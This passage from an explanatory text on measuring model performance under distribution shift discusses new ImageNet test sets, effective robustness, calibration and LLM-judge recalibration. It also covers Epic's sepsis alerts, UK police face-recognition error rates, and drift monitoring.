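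Both rates have to be measured on the same version of the model, with the same filters and settings. Otherwise, a developer could report attack success with a strict filter and false refusals with a lenient one. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without announcing it, so two figures published a few weeks apart may describe different systems. The harmless requests should also resemble what people actually ask, because Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on curated prompts may not suit real ones.

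## Experiments with distribution shift

Testers can apply noise and attacks to data they already have, but to study a natural distribution shift they have to collect new data. No attack budget or severity level describes how far the new data are from the old. One way to keep the difference small is to build a second test set by the same procedure as the first.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

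By 2019, researchers had been developing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so the classifiers might have performed well on those images but worse on new ones. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using photographs from the same sources and following the original labelling instructions. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new images than on the original ones.

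| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |

The more accurate classifiers lose fewer percentage points of accuracy under distribution shift, but their error rates grow by a larger factor. Which classifiers rank as more robust therefore again depends on whether robustness is measured by the drop in accuracy or the ratio of error rates.

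Chance can't explain the drops, since a sample of 10,000 images fixes accuracy to within about one percentage point. Another possibility was that developers had tuned their classifiers too closely to the old images. In that case the newest classifiers, with the most tuning behind them, should lose the most, but they tend to lose the least. In percent, the fitted lines are

new CIFAR-10 accuracy = 1.69 × old − 72.7,

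new ImageNet accuracy = 1.11 × old − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 images was worth about 1.7 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, the ImageNet scores returned almost to their old level. Small choices in cleaning a data set can therefore move accuracy by more than 10 points, which they equate with about five years of progress at the time.

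### Accuracy on the line

A straight line can't describe the whole range of accuracies. The one for CIFAR-10 predicts a negative score for any classifier below 43%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, therefore transformed both scores before fitting:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With b = 1 and a = −0.5, clean accuracies of 70%, 90% and 98% become 51%, 78% and 94%. The drops are 19, 12 and 4 points, although all three classifiers lie on one line.

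Miller and colleagues trained over 3,000 models and found that such lines often fit very well. On one new CIFAR-10 test set, the line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. On satellite photographs from later years, scored by the region of the world where each model did worst, it explained 98.4% among 162 models. Nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression fell on the same lines as modern networks. More training data or longer training moved a model along its line but not off it. The fit was looser for animal photographs from cameras in new places, where the line explained 88% of the variation for networks first trained on ImageNet and a different line explained 54% for the rest.

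A simple calculation shows why a line can appear. Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary. A linear classifier that outputs the sign of w·x has accuracy

Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)).

If a shift multiplies Σ by γ² and leaves the means unchanged, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) is divided by γ for every classifier, whatever its weights w, so all classifiers lie on one line with slope 1/γ. If the shift adds variance in only some directions, classifiers that rely on those directions lose more accuracy, and no single line fits. Miller and colleagues use a Gaussian model of this kind to explain one of their exceptions, CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The noise is equally strong in every direction, but the images vary much more in some directions than others, so adding the noise changes the shape of Σ.

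### Effective robustness

If shifted accuracy rises predictably with clean accuracy, a new training method may look robust only because it makes a better classifier overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a way to separate the two. They define effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's clean and shifted accuracy, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy achieve. With the ImageNet line above as β, a model with a clean accuracy of 76% should get about 64% on the new images. If it gets 66%, its effective robustness is about 2 points.

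Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 ordinary ImageNet models and evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial corruptions and attacks at best weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts. The main exceptions above the line were some models trained on far more data, and their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 classes of image was 2.1 points above the line, and networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs were 1.5 points above it. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below the line.

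A method can also produce a positive ρ while making a model less accurate under shift. On video frames, where each model was scored on its worst frame among close neighbours, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for the ResNet-50 networks, accuracy on those worst frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without such training. Adversarial training had reduced clean accuracy so much that the expected score, β(acc₁), fell even further than the actual one. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for a second figure, relative robustness, which is the method's shifted accuracy minus that of the same model without the method. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore both figures and compare acc₂.

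The baseline depends on how the test set was built. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than that network score near chance on it, while scores rise steeply for more accurate models, so the baseline bends sharply at the ResNet-50's accuracy. A model's effective robustness on ImageNet-A depends on which side of the bend it falls.

### Where the line breaks

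For tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, Miller and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy. Among networks with 95% clean accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each network did not remove the spread. There is therefore no useful β for this shift.

Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, found a similar split on a much smaller scale. They scanned 16 pieces of fruit and vegetables with five MRI protocols and trained classifiers to tell kiwis, limes, apples and onions apart from measurements of brightness, shape and texture. One set of classifiers used all 107 measurements, and the other used only 8 that earlier work had found stable across protocols. The reported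 ratios imply that both sets had F1 scores close to 1 under the original protocol. Under the largest change of protocol, F1 stayed above 0.86 with the stable measurements but fell to 0.29 with all 107, which is not much better than guessing among four classes.

The line relating clean accuracy to shifted accuracy can even slope downwards. Suppose an X-ray classifier that examines only the lungs is right 90% of the time at any hospital. A second classifier reads only a tag in the corner of the film, which matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases at the first hospital and is random elsewhere. The second classifier is more accurate at the first hospital (95% against 90%) but less accurate at the others (50% against 90%). Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data and many irrelevant features can be enough to make clean and shifted accuracy negatively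 correlated, even without a shortcut like the tag. They also prove a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under these conditions.

An upward line can also hide such a failure. In a shifted test set where a shortcut still works for 80% of cases, one model might score 88% on those cases and 80% on the rest, while another scores 96% and 55%. Their averages are 86.4% and 87.8%, so the second model appears better although it is 25 points worse where the shortcut fails. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports results on Waterbirds, a standard data set in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 57.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. Kumar perturbed the training images and looked for those whose predicted label flipped, on the theory that a network fits exceptions to the shortcut one by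 one and therefore less securely. Rebalancing the training data around these images raised the worst-group accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

Accuracy by group is hard to measure when a group is tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that validation scores averaged over groups were too optimistic for every corrected model and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. Some choices were based on two minority examples. A classifier that guesses between two classes has a one-in-four chance of getting both examples right, so a developer who tries 20 independent settings will almost certainly find one that appears to have solved the problem.

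The older benchmarks may also be less useful now as tests of distribution shift. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the supposedly different domains in standard benchmarks are poorly separated. CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, also achieves high accuracy on these benchmarks. Together, these results suggest that the benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the models were trained on similar images.

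### Scoring probabilities as shift grows

Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's confidence falls along with its performance. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used the Brier score, log loss and ECE to compare several ways of producing probabilities under increasing shift. One method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant T, fitted on clean validation data, before converting them to probabilities. Another, dropout, switches off random parts of the network and averages many predictions. A third, an ensemble, averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

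Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 ImageNet-C corruptions to images at five strengths. For predicting clicks on advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values. The table gives the median of each measure over the shifted tests. Lower values are better for every measure.

| Method | ImageNet: Brier | Log loss | ECE | Ad clicks: Brier | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
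| Ordinary network | 0.733 | 2.91 | 0.102 | 0.385 | 0.788 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.726 | 2.84 | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.829 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.754 | 3.05 | 0.043 | 0.373 | 0.577 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble | 0.667 | 2.45 | 0.032 | 0.366 | 0.552 | 0.100 |

On ImageNet, dropout has less than half the ECE of the ordinary network, so its confidence matches its accuracy better. But its Brier score and log loss are worse, so its probabilities are less informative overall. For ad clicks, the ensemble has the best Brier score and log loss but a slightly worse ECE than the ordinary network. A tester who reported only ECE would therefore pick different methods from one who used Brier score or log loss.

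These Brier scores sum the squared errors over all classes, so they run from 0 to 2. The formula in the paper also divides by the number of classes, but the reported values are too large for that. About a quarter of the advertisements received clicks, so forecasting 25% every time would give a Brier score of 0.375 and a log loss of 0.562. At the median shift, the ordinary network does worse than this constant forecast on both measures, and only the ensemble does better on both, though only slightly. The ensemble still has a worse ECE than the constant forecast, at 0.100 compared with about zero.

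Temperature scaling helps when the shift is small, but it helps less as the shift grows. If a network's 0.95 predictions are right 90% of the time on clean data, a temperature of 1.34 corrects them to 0.90. If shift then lowered their accuracy to 60%, the correct temperature would be about 7.3, but the one fitted on clean data would still give 0.90. For ad clicks, the fitted temperature made the median Brier score worse than no correction.

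Ensembles were the most consistent method, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not have the same effect, so size alone does not explain the benefit. The ranking was different on handwritten digits, where a method that learns a distribution over each weight had the lowest accuracy on clean images but the best Brier score when the images were heavily rotated. The researchers had trouble getting this method to work on larger problems, and they warn that results on digits are weak evidence about performance on other data.

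### Do newer models stay calibrated?

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newer image models ViT and MLP-Mixer stayed better calibrated under distribution shift than older networks. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images, but their calibration changed less under shift.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) suggests a less flattering reason for some of the improvement. Current models were often underconfident on clean images. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the underconfidence and lowers ECE. For example, a model might have 75% confidence and 85% accuracy on clean images, then 68% confidence and 66% accuracy under shift. Its ECE improves from 0.10 to 0.02, but if we score its confidence as a forecast of being right, the Brier score worsens from 0.138 to 0.225 because the model makes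 more than twice as many mistakes. Reporting whether confidence is above or below accuracy, as well as the size of the gap, would show that the model went from underconfident to slightly overconfident.

The improvement is also not universal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large models for satellite images under simulated cloud. At the third level of cloud, temperature scaling fitted on clear images slightly raised one model's ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly. A final layer based on a Gaussian process, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' fruit experiment, temperature scaling also did little, but adding varied scans to the training data cut ECE by 35%.

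### Recalibrating language-model judges

The same problem affects language models that grade other models' answers. A team may correct such a judge's scores by checking them against correct answers in one domain, such as mathematics, then apply the same correction in another, such as summaries. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether these corrections carry over. Eight judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct, for 40 questions in each of eight domains. For each judge and each ordered pair of domains, the researchers fitted a correction on 24 questions from the first domain and tested it on 24 from the second, for a total of 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 transfers. Five more judges and answers from a second model brought the total to 1,176.

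They use the Brier score and log loss as the main outcomes and ECE only as a secondary one, because a judge that gives every answer the same score can have an ECE of zero. The small size of the tests is another reason, since 24 questions split into four bins leave only six in each.

The accuracy gap between the two domains, an obvious warning sign, correlated only weakly with the harm from Platt scaling, a common correction. The correlation was 0.25 in the main experiment, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 with answers from the second model. It rose to 0.44 when the researchers calculated the gap from the same labels as the outcome, so reusing labels would have made the gap look much more useful. The test is not decisive, because the researchers estimated accuracy in each domain from just 16 labels. This can give the measured gap a standard error of up to 18 percentage points,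 enough noise to weaken any correlation.

A small example shows why more labels would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a judge scores half of the answers 0.25 and half 0.75, and in the first domain each score matches the fraction of those answers that are right. The scores still match in one new domain, but in another, 75% of the answers scored 0.25 are right and 25% of those scored 0.75. Half of all answers are right in every domain, so the accuracy gap is zero for both new domains, but the calibration error is 0 in the first new domain and 0.5 in the second.

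The gap does give a lower bound. For a correction whose average output matched accuracy in the first domain,

calibration error in the new domain ≥ accuracy gap − change in average corrected score.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 50% while the average score falls only from 0.80 to 0.75, the error is at least 0.25. Afrin and Shihab turned this bound into a formal test for rejecting a correction, but it needs many labels. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain, the test rejected only 13% of the corrections that were off by more than 0.10.

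Sixteen labels from the new domain are better used to fit a correction directly. Temperature scaling has one parameter, and Platt scaling adds a second that can shift all the scores up or down.

| Correction | Labels from | Mean change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | First domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | First domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | New domain (16) | −0.136 | 12% |
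| Temperature scaling | New domain (16) | −0.171 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 9% and 34%, but those two rows differ in both method and labels. With temperature scaling in both cases, new labels reduce the share made worse only from 13% to 9%, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Choosing the simpler correction seems to matter at least as much as using new labels.

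The judges' mean Brier score before correction was also poor, at 0.414, while always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The best correction brings the mean to about 0.243, barely better than always answering 0.5. A high temperature pulls every score towards 0.5, so much of the gain probably comes from reducing overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge tested, started at 0.232. Platt scaling from another domain worsened its score by 0.052, and Platt scaling with 16 new labels improved it by the same amount.

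A pooled Platt correction improved the probabilities but made the decisions worse. Answers were accepted at a score of 0.5 or more, and the correction moved many scores below that threshold. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Recalibrating a judge therefore requires reconsidering its threshold too.

### Predicting where cars will go

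Shift also affects models that predict quantities. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (August 2026) tested models that forecast vehicles' paths, using about 45,000 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. They created shifts by dividing the same scenes in different ways, so they needed no new data. One division held back the 15% of scenes most relevant to safety. Another held back scenes with the most bystanders who did not affect the car, and erased those bystanders, which should leave the right prediction unchanged. A third held back unusual road layouts.

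The main errors are distances in metres between the true path and the closest of six predicted ones. Unlike MSE, they do not square the distances. Navarro and colleagues combine five error measures into two scores. For each measure, let m be the model's error and r that of a reference. The score is

√[(r_seen / m_seen) × (r_unseen / m_unseen)],

averaged over the five measures, with higher values better. For quality, the reference is a naive model that uses only the car's own past movement. For stability, the reference is the same model trained and tested on a random division of the scenes. Averaging the published scores over the three shifts gives the following results. The last column is the share of safety-relevant scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 cm of another road user.

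| Model | Quality | Stability | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 6.6% |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 3.2% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 7.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 7.8% |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 | 5.3% |

The naive model is the most stable but by far the least accurate, as expected of a model whose accuracy has little room to fall. AutoBot is the least stable. Its collision rate rose by 45% from the seen to the safety-relevant scenes, but it is still the lowest of any model. Wayformer has the best quality even though its predicted paths collide more often than the naive model's. Its error at the end of the path is about a fifth of the naive model's, which outweighs its modest loss on collisions when the ratios are averaged.

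The stability score does not isolate the effect of shift, because it includes the seen scenes. On the safety-relevant division, Wayformer's final error rises from 2.11 m on seen scenes to 2.36 m on unseen ones, or 11%, yet its stability is 1.03, which suggests a slight improvement. Removing the dangerous scenes made the seen part easier than a random sample, on which the error was 2.31 m, and the lower error on seen scenes offset the higher error on unseen ones. The error on unseen scenes alone, compared with that of a model trained on a random division, would be easier to interpret.

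One of the five measures is based partly on the Brier score. It adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the final distance, where p is the probability the model gave to the closest path. Subtracting the final distance leaves the penalty. For Wayformer, the penalty is 0.479 on the seen scenes and 0.491 on the safety-relevant ones, so the drop in performance comes almost entirely from the paths rather than the probabilities.

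### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model could avoid some of these errors by recognising inputs unlike its training data and leaving them to a person. A detector's performance, measured by FPR95 with unfamiliar inputs as positives, depends greatly on how unfamiliar those inputs are. Suppose a detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the two means are d apart.

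| d | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (near shift) | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 (far shift) | 0.98 | 9% |

For a bird classifier, a near shift might be a species missing from the training data, and a far shift might be street signs. At d = 1, catching 95% of the unfamiliar birds would mean also sending 74% of the familiar ones to a person for review, even though the AUROC of 0.76 looks tolerable.

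In Ovadia and colleagues' tests with digits, most methods gave very confident predictions for images that were not digits. When CIFAR-10 networks were shown photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the most uncertain predictions, although ensembles were better on corrupted photographs. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA from 10 groups of bacteria and added DNA from 60 other groups to the test data. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

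Detectors also don't reliably find the inputs a model gets wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) points out that many detectors fail when an input contains a strong shortcut, because the model still assigns high confidence to its wrong answer. For example, an X-ray with a misleading hospital tag may closely resemble the training images.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a hospital has thousands of new films but no diagnoses, the distance between the old and new inputs is a poor basis for estimating how much accuracy the model has lost. The tissue-slide experiment tested all the networks on the same two sets of slides, so any distance between the sets was the same for each network. Yet among networks with 95% clean accuracy, the loss ranged from nothing to about 45 percentage points. Miller and colleagues note that theoretical bounds based on such distances limit the change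 in accuracy but do not show where within those limits it will fall.

Distances between a model's own features or outputs can differ from model to model. But Guillory and colleagues (2021) found that common feature distances did not reliably estimate lost accuracy. Afrin and Shihab included the Wasserstein distance between a judge's scores in the two domains when predicting the judge's Brier score after correction. The distance's estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.51), while the Brier score on 16 labelled answers was a useful predictor. That experiment concerned probabilities in small samples, so it does not rule out a link between the distance and accuracy in other settings.

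Other methods use the model's confidence or its predictions:

- Guillory and colleagues take the fall in average confidence as an estimate of the fall in accuracy.
- Garg and colleagues (2022) find the confidence threshold above which the share of clean cases equals the clean accuracy. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.
- Lu and colleagues (2023) compute the cost of transporting the predicted probabilities on the new data to the class frequencies in the old data.
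- *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the share of cases on which two networks give the same answer. Where clean and shifted accuracy lie on a line, clean and shifted agreement tend to lie on nearly the same one, and a tester can fit the agreement line without labels.

The transport method is designed for a model that starts to overuse one class. Suppose half of all patients are ill, but on new films the model calls 80% healthy and 20% ill, always with 90% confidence. Average confidence implies an error rate of 10%, but if half are still ill, at least 30% of the calls must be wrong. To match the old frequencies, the plan with the smallest average distance pairs 30% of the films with "ill" instead of the predicted "healthy", at a distance of 0.9 each, and the other 70% with their predicted label, at 0.1 each. This gives an estimated error of 34%. But if the disease has become rarer, so that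 only 26% are ill and the model's probabilities are correct, the true error is 10% and the transport estimate is 24 points too high.

Another invented case shows how the first two methods differ. On clean films, a classifier has a confidence of 0.95 for 80% of cases and about 0.70 for the rest. Both confidence levels match the actual accuracy, so overall accuracy is 90%. On new films, each group makes up half of the cases. Average confidence falls by 7.5 points, which gives an estimated accuracy of 82.5%. The threshold that matches the clean accuracy lies in the middle of the less confident group, and 75% of the new films are above it, which gives an estimate of 75%.

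| What is true of the new films | True accuracy | Error of confidence estimate | Error of threshold estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each confidence level is as accurate as before | 82.5% | 0 points | −7.5 points |
| Less confident predictions are right half the time | 72.5% | +10 points | +2.5 points |
| Every correct diagnosis is the opposite of what it would have been | 17.5% | +65 points | +57.5 points |

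The films and the model's outputs are identical in all three rows. Any method that uses only the films and outputs must give the same answer for all three, so no such method can work under every concept shift.

Afrin and Shihab prove the corresponding result for calibration. Suppose all the new cases look identical, and the true probability is 0.25 in one possible world and 0.75 in another. A procedure without new labels must output the same number in both, however many unlabelled cases it has, so it is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

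The hospital can rule out the worst possibilities with a few labels. With 16 diagnoses, it would expect the classifier to be right about 13 times if the first row of the table is correct and about 3 times if the last row is. It would need about 125 diagnoses to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the first row from the second at the usual 5% significance level.

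## Evidence from systems in use

Data from systems in use can reveal problems with thresholds and workload that benchmarks leave out, but are harder to interpret. In an experiment, the tester chooses the threshold, the mix of cases and the correct answers. A system in use runs at a threshold chosen for practical reasons, on whatever cases arrive, and its users act on the output before anyone knows whether it was correct.

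### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model to warn staff about it, made by the patient-record software company Epic Systems. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 sepsis cases. This gives a false negative rate of 67%, a false positive rate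 of 17% and a precision of 12%.

Even the 843 cases it caught overstate its usefulness, because doctors had already given most of those patients timely antibiotics. Only 183 had not received them, or about one in every 38 flagged stays. AUROC does not distinguish between patients doctors are already treating and patients they have overlooked.

Epic's results and Michigan's differed partly because they labeled sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The first version of Epic's tool also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection.

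In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had just started using it. For each health system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

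| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC is much better than in 2021, but it doesn't show how much the right threshold varies between hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. AUROC and precision also rank the sites differently. MetroHealth has the best AUROC and the lowest false positive rate, but its alerts are wrong more often than Oregon's because fewer of its patients have sepsis. With Oregon's base rate, MetroHealth's error rates would give a precision of about 51%.

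The table counts each visit once, however many alerts it produced. Wong and colleagues also counted every score and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

The results also leave out some of the sickest patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If we count them as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to 42%. A warning would have given little notice for these patients, but the 60% figure still overstates the share of all sepsis cases at Michigan that the model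 would catch.

The sites differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why the model works better at some of them. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before admission, and Emory and MetroHealth had more cases that began in the emergency department. But patients at Michigan and Oregon also stayed longer and received more scores, with a median of 93 per patient at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. Each extra score is another chance of a false alarm. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A controlled experiment could vary these factors one at a time, but four health systems are too few to separate them.

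### When alerts change the labels

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if organ damage occurred around the time of a suspected infection. They identified suspected infections from doctors' orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert can prompt a doctor to place these orders, so a false alarm may count as a true positive.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 13 have sepsis, and misses another 9. Its precision is 13% and its sensitivity is 59%. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for five more of the flagged patients, who have organ damage from another cause, the records will show 18 true positives. Precision rises to 18% and sensitivity to 67%, although the model's scores haven't changed. If an alert instead leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the records will count a correct warning as a false alarm.

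Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. However, all four health systems had already used alerts from the first version, so the earlier records may contain the same distortion.

The comparison between the two versions also favors the second, because only its alerts could influence the labels. The first version continued to score the same patients silently, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. The second version is probably still better, because its AUROC remained between 0.80 and 0.90 on scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. Running both versions silently would have been a fairer test, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

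### Police face searches

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for faces that match an image from a crime, such as a frame from a security camera. They run about 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for someone who is in the database.

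That figure covers only one kind of error. The other occurs when a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns a possible match, which can make an innocent person a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured both, using photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. The false positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned anyone with a similarity score above the threshold.

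| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, all | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the average false positive rate is 2.7%, but the rate for Black women is almost 10%. A threshold of 0.90 removes the false positives, but the software then finds only 83% of Black men, compared with 99% of Asian men. If the Home Office's "over 99%" figure comes from this test, the police threshold must be about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are large.

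The average also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory's volunteers were fairly evenly divided by sex and ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.70, the false positive rate is 34% with all groups weighted equally but 13% with groups weighted by arrest numbers, because most people arrested are white men. With the arrest weights, Black women account for about 1% of the searches but 9% of the people wrongly returned as the best match.

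Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders raised the threshold after learning of these differences in September 2024, then reversed the decision the following month. The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The Home Office and police leaders would not disclose the current threshold.

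Suppose the higher threshold worked as 0.90 did in the laboratory test, finding 92% of the people in the database and returning no false matches. If 14% of searches returned someone, about 15% must have been for people in the database. At the old threshold, the software would then need a false positive rate of about 48% to return a match in 56% of searches, and nearly three quarters of the searches that returned anyone would have returned only the wrong people. The drop could also have occurred because police images are worse than the test photographs, so the higher threshold rejected many correct matches. Both may be true, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed, and police would have to check the matches to know how many useful leads they lost.

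There are two reasons to expect more errors in police use than in the test. The volunteers' faces were mostly in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police images may come from doorbell and dashboard cameras. The police database is also about 105 times larger, so it contains more people who might resemble the face in the image. If every stored photograph had the same independent chance of causing a false match, a rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in the police database. The true figure could be quite different, because some faces are much easier to confuse than others and the police database has a different mix of people.

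The Home Office plans to replace the software. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the replacement made no errors of either kind on the same photographs across a wide range of thresholds. The replacement is clearly better, but only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. By the earlier calculation for samples with no errors, up to about 5% of Black women could still be at risk of a false match under the test conditions.

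### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Nobody has measured these error rates for actual police searches. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that forces generally couldn't show that the searches had improved performance, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that forces must audit 1% of their search records, but only two had audited the correct number. Another 22 had sent incomplete figures or none. Auditing the searches that returned someone could provide an estimate of how many matches were wrong. Estimating how many people the software missed would be much harder, because there is rarely a way to tell from a search that returns nobody whether the person was in the database.

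Live face recognition has the same problem. Essex Police reported one false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Since nearly everyone scanned is not on the watchlist, the false positive rate is about 0.0003%. The false negative rate is unknown because no one knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert.

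In medicine, the missing outcomes often arrive later, but a model's errors can take longer to appear than its correct results. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and a model flags 80 of them. Biopsies confirm those 80 within a month, but only 2 of the 20 missed cancers have caused symptoms by then. A hospital that calculates the false negative rate after one month gets 2/82, or 2.4%, when the true rate is 20%. If the model gets worse, the hospital may not find out for a year or more.

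### How drift alarms work

Because outcomes arrive late, some hospitals and companies watch for changes in the inputs instead. A drift monitor compares each new window of films with a reference window, such as 1,000 films from the month when staff last checked the model. The monitor can take one number from each film, such as its brightness or the model's score, calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two windows' distributions of that number, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit.

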